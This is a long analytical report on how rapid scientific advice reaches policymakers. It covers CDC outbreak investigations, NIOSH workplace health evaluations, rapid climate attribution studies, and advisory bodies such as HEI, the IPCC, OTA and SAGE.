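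Investigators then write a case definition, a rule for deciding who counts as part of the outbreak. A rule that is too narrow leaves out real cases, and one that is too broad includes people who are ill for other reasons. In 1976, a team in Philadelphia was studying a mysterious pneumonia among people who had been in one conference hotel. Some patients had the same symptoms but had never entered the hotel, so the team classified them separately as having "Broad Street pneumonia." Laboratory scientists later found the bacterium and developed a blood test, which showed that both groups had the same illness, Legionnaires' disease. The team could then add the Broad Street cases to the total because it had recorded them separately.

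Interviewing patients alone rarely reveals the cause of an outbreak. If most of them ate oysters, the team still needs to know how many healthy people did too, so it also interviews a comparison group. Suppose 16 of 20 patients and 5 of 20 healthy neighbors had eaten raw oysters. The odds of having eaten them are 16/4, or 4, among patients and 5/15, or 0.33, among neighbors, which gives an odds ratio of 12. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 2.7 to 53, but even an odds ratio of 2.7 would suggest that the oysters were the source. If 10 patients and 8 neighbors had eaten them, the odds ratio would be 1.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.2, and the team would have learned almost nothing about whether the oysters were to blame.

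Forty interviews can therefore be enough when a cause has a large effect, as contaminated food usually does, but they would be far too few to measure a small risk, such as a chemical that raises the rate of a common cancer by 10%.

In 1961, an epidemiologist in Pascagoula, Mississippi, found the likely source of a hepatitis A outbreak in a day. The outbreak threatened to disrupt a company that built nuclear submarines. The epidemiologist found patients' numbers in a local directory, interviewed some of them by telephone and then called an equal number of people who were not ill. By that evening, the answers strongly suggested that the source was raw shellfish. Before the epidemiologist had spoken to every patient, officials publicized the finding and told people to stop eating raw shellfish. The remaining interviews confirmed the finding.

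Brachman and Thacker recommend analyzing the data at the end of every day, because more people fall ill while a team waits for the complete data set. Waiting does give a more certain answer.

Early answers can also be wrong. In 2008 about 1,400 people in 43 states, the District of Columbia and Canada caught the same strain of *Salmonella*. The first evidence pointed to tomatoes, and investigators only later identified jalapeño and serrano peppers as the main source. People often eat the two together, as in salsa, so comparing what patients and healthy people ate can easily implicate the wrong one. A warning about the wrong food costs its growers money and leaves people eating the contaminated one.

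Outbreak investigators have a check that writers of a literature review lack. After a warning, health departments keep counting cases, and if people keep falling ill, the team tests another explanation. The check is imperfect because many outbreaks end on their own, so a fall in cases may seem to confirm advice that made no difference.

### The record since 1946

Thacker and colleagues counted 4,484 Epi-Aids between 1946 and 2005, involving 2,815 EIS officers. The number rose from 136 in the first decade to more than 1,000 in each of the third and fourth, then fell to 846 in the last. They think it fell because state and local health departments had become able to handle more outbreaks themselves.

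The reports also became more rigorous. In the decade to 1965, 65% contained no statistics. That share fell to 47% in the next decade, 22.5% in the one after that and 3% in the decade to 2005. Computers and better training account for much of the change, and both were in place before any particular outbreak began. Thacker and colleagues did not grade the quality of the statistics, but they noted that reports rarely included power calculations, which show whether a study is large enough to detect the effect being studied.

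Some Epi-Aids clearly changed policy. After an investigation in Alaska linked three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles to deaths in 1983, testimony to the Consumer Product Safety Commission led to a nationwide ban. Investigations in 1988 and 1989 linked L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement, to a serious muscle and blood disease, and the Food and Drug Administration recalled it. In the 1970s investigators traced *Salmonella* infections in children to baby turtles from pet shops, and a ban on selling the turtles followed. These are instrumental uses of evidence, and they are more convincing than officials' recollections because the decisions are on record. But they are selected successes, and Thacker, who worked at CDC, and Sencer, who had retired from it, did not report how often officials ignored a recommendation.

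Coronado and colleagues counted 807 Epi-Aids from 2005 to 2014, or about 81 a year. This period overlaps with the earlier count by one year. About 78% of the investigations concerned infectious diseases, and 20% took place abroad, in 68 countries. By June 2015, 394 of them, or 48.8%, had led to at least one publication. CDC had not regularly tracked publications before, so nobody knows whether this rate is higher or lower than in earlier decades.

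| Where the findings appeared | Publications | Median time from start of investigation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* | 131 | 196 days | 11 to 1,398 days |
| Scientific journals | 280 | 828 days | 82 to 2,858 days |

An official who waited for the journal article would typically have waited more than two years. The inviting health department gets the advice much sooner, first in person and then in a written report. CDC marks these reports as preliminary and not for publication, partly because they may identify patients or hospitals. So for about half of the investigations, scientists elsewhere had no published account to check or learn from. Some of the missing accounts may have been published after Coronado and colleagues stopped counting.

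Publishing in stages narrows the gap. During the 1976 Legionnaires' disease investigation, CDC's weekly report published its first account less than a week after the agency heard of the outbreak, followed by four updates. The last update reported the discovery of the bacterium 11 months before the peer-reviewed article appeared.

### Health Hazard Evaluations

Workers who think their job is making them ill can request a federal investigation. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the part of CDC that studies hazards at work, offers free Health Hazard Evaluations under laws from 1970 and 1977. According to *The Health Hazard Evaluation Program at NIOSH*, an assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a request can come from an employer, a union or an employee who represents at least two others. In a work area with three or fewer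 people, one employee is enough.

NIOSH doesn't need the employer's permission to investigate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority for investigations* (2016) lets its officers enter a workplace "without delay" to examine processes, equipment and records. This partly addresses the worry that whoever commissions a study will ask only convenient questions, because the people exposed to a hazard can ask questions too. But NIOSH can't enforce safety standards, so an employer can ignore its recommendations unless a regulator steps in.

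A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the process. The request form takes about 12 minutes to fill out and is available in eight languages. NIOSH decides that about a quarter of requests need a site visit and answers the rest by letter or telephone. Staff interview employees informally on about 70% of visits. They also measure exposures on about 70%, typically by having about 25 employees wear a sampling device, and hand out questionnaires on about 30%, to an average of 100 people. NIOSH sends its findings to the employer, the employees' representatives, the safety regulator and the state health department, and puts the final report online without naming the company.

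An investigation can be useful even when it is inconclusive. Managers at a paper mill asked for help with an outbreak of blastomycosis, a lung infection caused by a fungus. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation (HHE) Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that 162 of 645 workers met the case definition. Investigators did not find the fungus in any sample from the site, but workers exposed to pooled water and visible mold seemed more likely to have been ill. NIOSH therefore advised the mill to maintain its ventilation, dry out wet areas and teach workers the symptoms. These measures are cheap and sensible whether or not the water was the source, so the mill didn't need to wait for proof.

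The final reports are slow. All five that NIOSH describes in detail for 2025 have case numbers from 2023 or 2024. Workplaces get faster advice from interim reports and letters, which they can act on while the full analysis continues.

Since 2000, NIOSH's *Followback Program* has also asked employers and employees what happened afterward, using questionnaires sent after the first visit, after the final report and a year later. Investigators sometimes return to repeat their measurements. Most rapid response services ask only the client. Asking both sides is better because workers may contradict an employer who exaggerates the improvements.

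The results are encouraging but incomplete. The National Academies' *Impacts of the Health Hazard Evaluation Program*, a chapter of the same assessment, reports a response rate of about 60%. Among 289 respondents who knew what had happened, 62% said the workplace had acted on the recommendations and another 12% said it planned to. If none of the workplaces that did not reply had acted, the share that acted would be below 40%. Most of the changes were to housekeeping, such as better cleaning. In a separate group of 68 respondents, 62% said employees' health had improved.

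The National Academies committee, which began work in 2007, scored the program 4 out of 5 for both relevance and impact. It could award only whole numbers and said that both scores would otherwise have been between 4 and 5. Its evidence for impact consisted mostly of examples. In one, the safety regulator used investigations of a pesticide that made workers sterile to help set a legal limit in 1979. The committee acknowledged that figures for illnesses or deaths prevented were generally unavailable, so its impact score is an informed judgment.

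The committee also criticized NIOSH for having no transparent written process for deciding which requests deserved a visit, and no formal arrangement for outside experts to review its reports. Some state and local health officials had never heard of the program. Emergencies such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 pulled staff away from ordinary requests. Site investigations had fallen from 126 in 1997 to 58 in 2006.

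### After the 2025 staffing cuts

Both services were still operating in 2026, but on a smaller scale. Gratas (2026) reported for Georgia's public broadcaster that CDC dismissed between a quarter and a third of its employees during 2025. The EIS nearly lost half of its officers to a federal hiring freeze before the health department granted an exemption, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. During the government shutdown that autumn, the administration fired 70 EIS officers and then rehired them. Officials blamed a coding error, according to Food Safety Magazine.

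CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) lists 95 officers in two classes as of February 2026. CDC had chosen 40 people from 274 applicants for the class starting that July, compared with a usual intake of about 80 a decade earlier, according to Coronado and colleagues. The update describes a sample of the year's Epi-Aids, including a measles outbreak in Texas and a mass exposure of guests to bats at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park. The highest case number in the sample is 11. The year's total may be higher, but it was probably far below the 81 a year from 2005 to 2014. Staffing may not be the only reason for the decline, since officers also work on many outbreaks without a formal Epi-Aid.

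The cuts at NIOSH went much deeper. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* (2026) reports that the 2025 layoffs affected roughly 90% of staff, and CBS News reported that the layoffs upended the Health Hazard Evaluations. The government reversed the layoffs in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026). By then 233 people, about 22% of the staff, had retired, resigned or otherwise left within a year, according to ISHN (2026), a trade magazine on workplace safety. Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

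The table compares the program's output in 2025 with the figures in its 2023 annual report and 2024 annual report.

| Year | Requests | Site visits and emergency deployments | Final reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 147 | 38 | 6 |
| 2024 | 165 | 29 | 15 |
| 2025 | 152 | 14 | 18 |

Workers and employers kept asking for help at about the same rate, but the number of visits fell by half in 2025. Visits had also fallen the year before, so the layoffs probably don't explain all of the decline. The rise in final reports doesn't show that the program is doing well, because those reports describe fieldwork from earlier years. Fewer visits in 2025 will probably mean fewer reports in 2026 and 2027.

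### Reviewing the method before the event

After almost every weather disaster, journalists and officials ask whether climate change caused it. World Weather Attribution, an international network of climate scientists, tries to answer that question. Its studies take only days or weeks, largely because other scientists have already reviewed the method. The group published its protocol in a peer-reviewed journal in 2020 and applies it to each new event it studies.

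The team first decides whether an event qualifies, mainly by how much harm it did to people. It then defines the event in numbers, for example as the hottest day of the year averaged over a particular area. Using weather records, the team estimates how rare such a day is today and how its rarity has changed as the world has warmed. It discards climate models that reproduce the area's past extremes badly and uses the rest to simulate both today's climate and one without human greenhouse gas emissions. Finally, the team combines the estimates from the records and the models and writes a public summary.

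Reviewing the protocol in advance means that months of argument about method happen when nobody is waiting for the answer. It also makes it harder for the team to pick the method that gives the most dramatic result, which is one reason systematic reviews have protocols.

This works because the question always has the same form. An outbreak team can agree on general steps beforehand but not on a hypothesis, because it doesn't yet know whether the source is a food, a water supply or an air conditioner. An AI incident investigation is likely to be more like an outbreak investigation in this respect.

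Even so, agencies that investigate unexpected events can get permissions in advance. US law requires a federal agency to publish a 60-day notice and obtain approval before it collects information from the public. If NIOSH had to do this for each workplace, sick workers would wait months for a questionnaire. Instead, it obtains one three-year approval that covers all its evaluations, and draws its questions from standard medical surveys.

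### Probability ratio and attributable fraction

Attribution studies compare two probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance in any one year of an event at least as extreme as the one that happened, in today's climate. The other, p0, is the chance of the same event in a climate without human-caused warming. The probability ratio is

PR = p1/p0

and the attributable fraction is

1 − 1/PR

Suppose a certain flood now has a 1 in 25 chance of happening each year and would have had a 1 in 100 chance without warming. The probability ratio is 4. A thousand years of today's climate would bring about 40 such floods instead of 10, so warming accounts for 30 of the 40. The attributable fraction is therefore 0.75, or 1 − 1/4.

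For extreme heat, a small difference in temperature can change the ratio enormously. Scientists fit a curve to the hottest day of each year, and for heat the curve usually has a ceiling, a temperature that the climate can't exceed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ceiling is 9°C above a typical year's hottest day, and that the chance of a year's hottest day being at least d degrees above the typical one is about (1 − d/9)⁵. Suppose also that warming has raised the whole curve by 2°C, so that a day 6°C above the typical hottest day now would have been 8°C above the typical one before the warming.

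| Degrees above today's normal | Chance today (p1) | Chance without warming (p0) | PR | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1 in 58 | 1 in 1,845 | 32 | 0.969 |
| 6°C | 1 in 243 | 1 in 59,049 | 243 | 0.996 |
| 7°C | 1 in 1,845 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |

The last event lies exactly at the old ceiling, where the chance falls to zero, so its ratio is infinite. One degree either way takes the ratio from 32 to infinity, but the attributable fraction changes little. The method therefore can't give a precise ratio for a very extreme heatwave, though the conclusion that warming was necessary for nearly all such events is much more secure.

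### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, temperatures in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia broke records by several degrees, and the heat contributed to hundreds of deaths. World Weather Attribution published its analysis on 7 July. Axios' *Study* (2021) reported the two main results, that the heat wave was a 1-in-1,000-year event and that it would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused climate change.

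With p1 at 1/1,000 and PR at 150, p0 is p1/PR, or 1/150,000, and the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/150, or 0.993. A million years of today's climate would include about 1,000 such heatwaves, compared with about seven without the warming. Both inputs match the study, but 150 is a minimum, so the heatwave may have been even rarer without warming and the attributable fraction is at least 0.993.

According to IFLScience, the team estimated that the heatwave was about 2°C hotter than it would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution. An unusual weather pattern produced most of the excess over a normal June day, so the 99.3% figure is not climate change's share of the heat. But the 2°C added by warming was enough to turn an almost impossible event into a very rare one.

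The 1-in-1,000 figure is the weakest part of the analysis. The temperatures were far above anything on record. When the scientists fitted their curve only to earlier years, the heatwave exceeded the maximum the curve allowed, even in today's climate. Scientific American's *Western Heat Wave ‘Virtually Impossible’ without Climate Change* (2021) described the event as nearly impossible even with climate change. To get a usable estimate, the team included the heatwave itself in the data, which assumes that it was a very rare chance event in a climate that otherwise behaves as expected. The team also considered whether warming had begun to interact with the weather in ways that make such heat much more common. They found no sign of this in the models, but if it were true, p1 would be too low.

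The journal version, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022), came out on 8 December 2022, seventeen months after the rapid report. It kept the main results that such a heat wave occurs about once in 1,000 years, would be at least 150 times rarer without climate change, and was about 2°C hotter because of it. It was more cautious about the rarity. The rapid report had attributed the 1-in-1,000 figure to "the most realistic statistical analysis", whereas the article calls it a first-order estimate and states the assumption behind it.

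An official who acted on the July report would therefore have had no reason to change course in December of the following year. This is good evidence that haste did not introduce a serious error, but it isn't an independent test. The article has 27 authors, the same number as the rapid team, and they used the same method on the same event. If the method were biased, both versions would share the bias. A better test would compare many rapid studies with later work by other groups.

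### Choice of events, uncertainty and publicity

Critics of rapid attribution can object that scientists study only events that attract attention. Disasters that climate change made worse may be more likely to make headlines than the storms and cold spells it prevented. The group answers that it selects events by the harm they did and publishes its results whatever they are. In 2021, for example, it found that climate change had played little part in a drought that contributed to hunger in Madagascar.

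This answer is good enough for a single study, because the probability ratio for one heatwave doesn't depend on which other events the group chose. It fails if somebody counts the group's studies to estimate what share of all disasters climate change worsens, because the group didn't choose events to represent all weather.

The choice of area is a more serious problem, because the team makes it after seeing what happened. A small box around Lytton, the village in British Columbia where some of the most extreme temperatures occurred, would have made the heatwave look even rarer, while a box covering half of North America would have made it look ordinary. The team chose an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, where most of the people affected lived. This choice is reasonable and follows the protocol, but the headline doesn't show how much the result depends on it. Repeating the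 calculation for one larger and one smaller area would show this, and would probably take hours because the team already has the data.

Another concern is the uncertainty of the estimates, since the ratio could be anywhere from 150 to infinity. The scientists reported the minimum rather than a middle figure, so if their assumptions hold, the number errs toward understating the effect of climate change. They also acknowledged that it was hard to quantify how rare the event was. How much this uncertainty matters to an official depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to open more cooling centers needs to know that such heat is becoming more likely, and even a tenfold error in the ratio would not change that. An engineer designing a power grid to survive all but a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave needs p1 itself, the least certain number in the study.

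The easiest criticism to understand is that the result was publicized before peer review. Western Today's *Study* was one of several news accounts that gave the result while noting that no journal had yet reviewed it. Headlines around the world used the phrase "virtually impossible", and a later correction would have reached far fewer people. Supporters reply that reviewers had already examined the method. They add that people will hear claims about the cause in the week after a disaster anyway, and that a careful estimate is better than a guess from a politician or a television presenter.

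The reply is convincing for events that resemble earlier ones, where the team only has to follow the protocol. The 2021 heatwave was different, and reviewers need to see judgments like the decision to include it in its own baseline. A climate team could arrange a quick check, as Uganda's rapid response service does for urgent briefs. It could give one outside statistician a day with the draft and ask only about the steps where the scientists had to depart from the usual method.

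## Boundary organizations

World Weather Attribution chooses its own events and answers to no government. This works for a heatwave study, which doesn't force anyone to spend money. When research may cost an industry billions, the losing side usually attacks the researchers as well as their methods. Governments have therefore sometimes set up boundary organizations, which work between scientists and policymakers and answer to both. The hope is that neither group can easily dismiss research from a body it helps oversee.

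### Guston's three conditions

*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out the political scientist David Guston's definition of a boundary organization. Such an organization produces things that scientists and policymakers can each use for their own purposes. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them, and is accountable to each side separately.

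The county educators who advise American farmers are a simple example. On the High Plains, they bring farmers and university scientists together to build computer models of the groundwater under the farms. Farmers can use the models to decide how much to pump, and scientists can use them to study the aquifer. A public university employs the educators, but an elected county committee helps set their priorities and can recommend hiring or firing them, so they have to satisfy both.

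Unlike boundary organizations, most advisory bodies are not accountable to both scientists and policymakers. A think tank may study the same questions and know the same officials, but it answers to its own board and donors. A regulator employs scientists, but it answers to the government and the courts, and it makes the decision itself. An ordinary expert committee brings in outside scientists, but the ministry picks the members, sets the question and can dissolve it.

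A similar term, boundary spanning, describes an activity rather than a type of organization. *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* (Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues, 2018) defines it as work that helps people who produce knowledge and people who use it to exchange what they know. A single researcher or a funder's staff can do this work. Bednarek and colleagues distinguish it from advocacy because boundary spanners aren't supposed to push a predetermined result. Their case for its benefits rests on their experience as practitioners.

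Guston and colleagues presented the value of boundary organizations as a hypothesis and held their workshop to see whether it was plausible, not to test it. Scholars still disagree about how widely the concept applies. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* (Bernstein and Compagnon, 2017) questions how useful it is for studying international bodies.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

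The best-known theory of why such bodies might work comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They argue that advice influences decisions only if its audience finds it credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to the decision) and legitimate (the product of a fair process). Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, because it answered questions that mattered little to the parties to the biodiversity treaty.

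Each audience makes these judgments for itself, so one group may find a document credible when another does not. State officials may trust an aquifer survey because the state's best geologists wrote it and other scientists reviewed it, while local landowners may distrust it because nobody who knows their land took part.

Improving one quality can damage another, or help it. The table gives the main examples from Cash and colleagues.

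| Change | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Involve officials to make the work more relevant | The science looks political | Local knowledge makes the findings more believable |
| Isolate the scientists to protect their credibility | They answer questions nobody asked, and people left out call the process unfair | None for the other two qualities |
| Add experts from groups previously left out | The work can look political to some | The process is fairer, and the new experts ask more relevant questions |
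| Include more interested groups to make the process fairer | The focus drifts away from what the main user needs | More decision-makers take part |

Cash and colleagues count timeliness as part of salience, so meeting a deadline can make advice more salient but less credible and legitimate. Suppose a fisheries minister has ten days to decide whether to close a fishery. The ministry phones three scientists it already knows and gets their advice on the ninth day. The advice is highly salient, but it is less credible because nobody outside the group has reviewed it, and less legitimate because the owners of small boats learn of it only after the minister has acted.

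Leaving people out can also make the advice wrong. Before the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's reports that catches were falling. The inshore fishermen thought the process was unfair, and they also had evidence that the scientists needed. The assessments took place over years, so haste isn't the only cause of such omissions, but a team with ten days is more likely to make them.

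An advisory body can keep some safeguards even in an emergency. Peer review and consultation take weeks, but publishing the advisers' names, interests and reasoning takes a few hours, so a deadline doesn't justify keeping them secret.

### What the cases prove

Cash and colleagues drew on a literature review, workshops and four sets of original case studies covering groundwater, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. Their best evidence comes from comparing similar places. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, state officials and federal and university scientists had been building groundwater models together since the 1970s, with local intermediaries coordinating the work. Several Texas water districts lacked such links. By the late 1990s, their managers wanted to limit pumping but had no model that would convince voters or show which limits would work.

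The comparison fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediaries. Texas law traditionally lets landowners pump the water beneath their land, while Nebraska treats groundwater as a public resource, so Nebraska's officials had more power to act on a model and more reason to build one. The El Niño comparison has a similar problem. A center serving Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands tailored its forecasts to local water managers, while forecasts in southern Africa often reached farmers late and in a form they couldn't interpret. Those farmers may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast, however good the organization behind it. In the crop-breeding case, the new arrangements were too recent for anyone to know their effects.

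The claim about thresholds is also hard to refute. Cash and colleagues say that the thresholds vary from issue to issue but do not say where they are. If officials ignore a report, a supporter of the theory can always conclude that one of the qualities was too low. To test the claim properly, researchers would ask the audience to rate the advice before the decision and then check whether the ratings predicted what officials did.

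A later paper by the same group drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, but adding cases doesn't solve these problems. Cash and Belloy (2020) revisited the theory in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World of Knowledge* and called their support for it tentative. None of the original four cases involved advice given within days, so the theory's account of haste is a reasonable inference that those cases did not test.

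The theory also concerns how much influence advice has, rather than how reliable it is. Officials in Uganda judged rapid response briefs largely by the institutions behind them, so they could find a brief credible even if it was wrong. A boundary organization might therefore make officials more willing to act on mistaken advice.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and American car makers did not trust each other's research. A 1977 law made manufacturers responsible for showing that their vehicles did not endanger public health, but EPA had little reason to believe the manufacturers' own studies. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to fund an independent body, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which opened in 1980.

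Guston and colleagues describe how the Health Effects Institute (HEI) works. EPA and the auto industry each paid about $3 million a year. Both approve appointments to HEI's board but have no say over its decisions. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. Sponsors tell HEI what research they need, but HEI chooses the researchers. One committee oversees the studies, and another reviews the results and publishes its critique alongside them.

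A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found that HEI's research was high-quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. HEI had apparently gained credibility and legitimacy in ways that made its work less salient. It responded by broadening its board, sponsorship and research topics, and by starting to reanalyze other researchers' data.

That last change led to its best-known project. The Six Cities Study, run from Harvard, had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults in 154 cities found a difference of 17%. EPA relied partly on these studies in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Industry and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants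 confidentiality.

Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to reanalyze its Six Cities Study, and the American Cancer Society later asked HEI to include the society's own study. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) gives the timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 1997 | Harvard offers HEI its data |
| June 1997 | HEI appoints an expert panel and holds a workshop for 75 people, including critics |
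| July 1997 | HEI invites research teams to apply, and 13 do |
| November 1997 | The board approves a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski |
| March 1998 | Everyone involved signs an agreement on access to the data |
| April 1998 | HEI presents the analysis plan for public comment |
| July 2000 | HEI posts the results |

The project took 39 months, and choosing the people and agreeing on access took the first 11. HEI did not consider anyone with ties to the original studies for the expert panel. People who had spoken publicly about the new limits were considered after HEI looked at what they had said and how.

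The team audited a sample of the original records, recalculated the results and then tried other methods. The recalculated difference in death rates was 28% for the Six Cities Study, compared with the original 26%, and 18% for the cancer society study, compared with 17%. The Six Cities figures are for a pollution difference of 18.6 micrograms per cubic meter of air, and the cancer society figures are for a difference of 24.5. For a difference of 10 micrograms, the recalculated figures are about 14% and 7%. The reanalysis confirmed each study's arithmetic but did not explain why one estimate was twice the other.

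The other methods mostly supported the original findings, but the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for the similarity of neighboring cities, and again when it added sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, to the analysis. Krewski's team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed and cautioned that no single study of this kind can prove cause and effect.

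The reanalysis came too late for the 1997 limits, but HEI had planned it for EPA's next review, which it expected to lead to new standards in 2002. The three-year project was fast enough because EPA took longer, finishing the review only in 2006. EPA lowered the daily limit to 35 micrograms and kept the annual limit at 15, according to its notice of the rule.

The reanalysis's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of later research. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* reports that many subsequent studies confirmed the Six Cities findings. The reanalysis probably mattered most as a defense against critics, who could no longer say that nobody independent had checked the data. This is closer to symbolic use than to a change of decision, but it is legitimate if the evidence is sound.

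The argument continued in 2018, when EPA itself proposed restricting the use of studies whose underlying data were not public, which would have affected the same two studies. The agency adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court struck it down within weeks. EPA's annual limit on fine particles has since fallen to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. According to the consultancy ALL4, a court ruling left that limit in force despite the agency's effort to have it thrown out.

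### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

The United Nations (UN) set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. It has 195 member governments and does no original research. Governments nominate scientists, and the panel's elected officers choose the report authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts review each report's first draft, and experts and governments review the second. A new UN panel on AI has been compared to the IPCC.

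In the best-known step, which comes last, government delegates and lead authors meet for a week or two and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. Every government must agree to every sentence, and the authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters themselves as a whole, without line-by-line approval. The IPCC fits Guston's definition well because this procedure gives each side a veto over the text that officials are most likely to read.

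The procedure has drawbacks. In 2014, governments removed material from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared that it would affect treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, where few officials would look for them. Requiring agreement on every line probably also favors cautious wording.

IPCC assessments take a long time. The IPCC published its first in 1990 and its sixth between 2021 and 2023, and the intervals between assessments have run from five to about eight years. For its 2021 report on the physical science, it drew on more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 review comments. The report came out in August and covered papers accepted by the end of January, so its evidence was at least six months old on publication.

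Long review doesn't guarantee accuracy. The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. The date came from an environmental group's report, not from peer-reviewed research. Some reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the authors left it in, and the IPCC didn't withdraw the claim until January 2010. The error was in a chapter, not in the summary that governments had approved line by line.

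The IPCC writes special reports on narrower questions. In December 2015, the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement asked it what effects warming of 1.5°C would have and how to stay below that level. The IPCC agreed in April 2016 and published the report in October 2018, 30 months later. The report went through the same review stages and line-by-line approval as a full assessment, but took less time because it covered less.

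The report concluded that staying near 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The British government had been waiting for the report, and a week later it asked its climate advisers whether to change the country's emissions target. Parliament adopted a net-zero target for 2050 in June 2019. The evidence of influence is unusually good because the request and the law can both be dated and the advisers relied heavily on the report.

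Approving the summary did not commit governments to the report's findings. At a UN climate conference two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal to "welcome" the report. The conference welcomed its "timely completion" instead.

At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments failed to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next full assessment. Some wanted it ready for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others objected that the schedule would leave too little time for scientists from developing countries to take part. Cash and colleagues note that developing countries had also complained about their small role in the IPCC's early years, which gives the objection weight. The objection also suits governments that would rather negotiate without a new report.

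### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on technical questions, from missile defense to genetic testing. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. OTA published about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

Guston and colleagues attribute the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) reputation for neutrality to its need to satisfy both parties. An analysis that favored the Democrats would have angered half the board, so staff laid out options that either party could use. Because OTA was accountable to two parties rather than to science and politics, they use it to illustrate the logic of dual accountability but don't include it among their five main cases.

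Critics complained, with some basis, that its reports came too late. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years, and a Congress lasts two years. Even if a committee asked for a report in the first month of a Congress, it might arrive just before an election or after the committee's chair had changed. A bill that died in the meantime would have to start again in the next Congress.

OTA's defenders replied that staff shared findings before publication by briefing committees, testifying at hearings and issuing shorter papers. Many of the issues also lasted longer than one Congress, so a report that missed one vote could still inform a later one.

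OTA could work faster when it reviewed existing studies on a narrow question. In March 1983, President Reagan signed a directive that expanded the use of lie detectors in leak investigations. Eight months later, OTA published a review that found little scientific support for using the tests to screen employees. In 1988, Congress barred most private employers from using them, and in 2003 a fuller report by the National Academies reached much the same conclusion as OTA. OTA's early answer held up for twenty years in this case, though one example can't establish that its quicker work was generally reliable.

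Lateness probably wasn't the main reason for OTA's closure. Republicans had won control of Congress in 1994 on a promise to cut spending, and Guston and colleagues describe OTA as primarily a sacrifice to that goal. It cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved little money but was a visible cut. OTA's neutrality may also have hurt it, since few members may be willing to defend a body that never helps their party win an argument.

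Congress was slow to replace the Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, began writing technology assessments in 2002 but set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. That team now also publishes two-page summaries of new technologies, which suit a busy legislator better than a two-year study.

### SAGE during COVID-19

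Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent membership. The government's chief scientific adviser assembles it for a particular crisis. It met for swine flu in 2009, the Icelandic volcanic ash cloud in 2010 and several later emergencies. It first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, more than a week before Britain confirmed its first cases, and met more than 100 times in all.

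SAGE was quick because much of its advisory structure already existed. Separate groups of modelers and behavioral scientists prepared papers, often within days, and SAGE then met and agreed on a summary for ministers, with confidence levels for many of its statements. But British planning had concentrated on influenza, so advisers had to work out how far the planning assumptions applied to a different virus.

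SAGE's early estimates show that haste can make advice less reliable. On 16 March 2020, its minutes recorded that cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later, with hospital data, SAGE estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. In two weeks, an epidemic grows about sixfold if it doubles every 5.5 days and sixteenfold if it doubles every 3.5 days. The two estimates measure different things, but a minister who relied on the slower one would have thought there was much more time to act. SAGE corrected itself within a week, which a body that published annually could not have done.

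Most of the public dispute was about legitimacy. The government at first kept the list of participants secret, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said this followed security advice. In April, the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings. The government replied that Cummings had listened and occasionally asked questions. Critics said scientists might speak less freely in front of someone who would help decide the policy.

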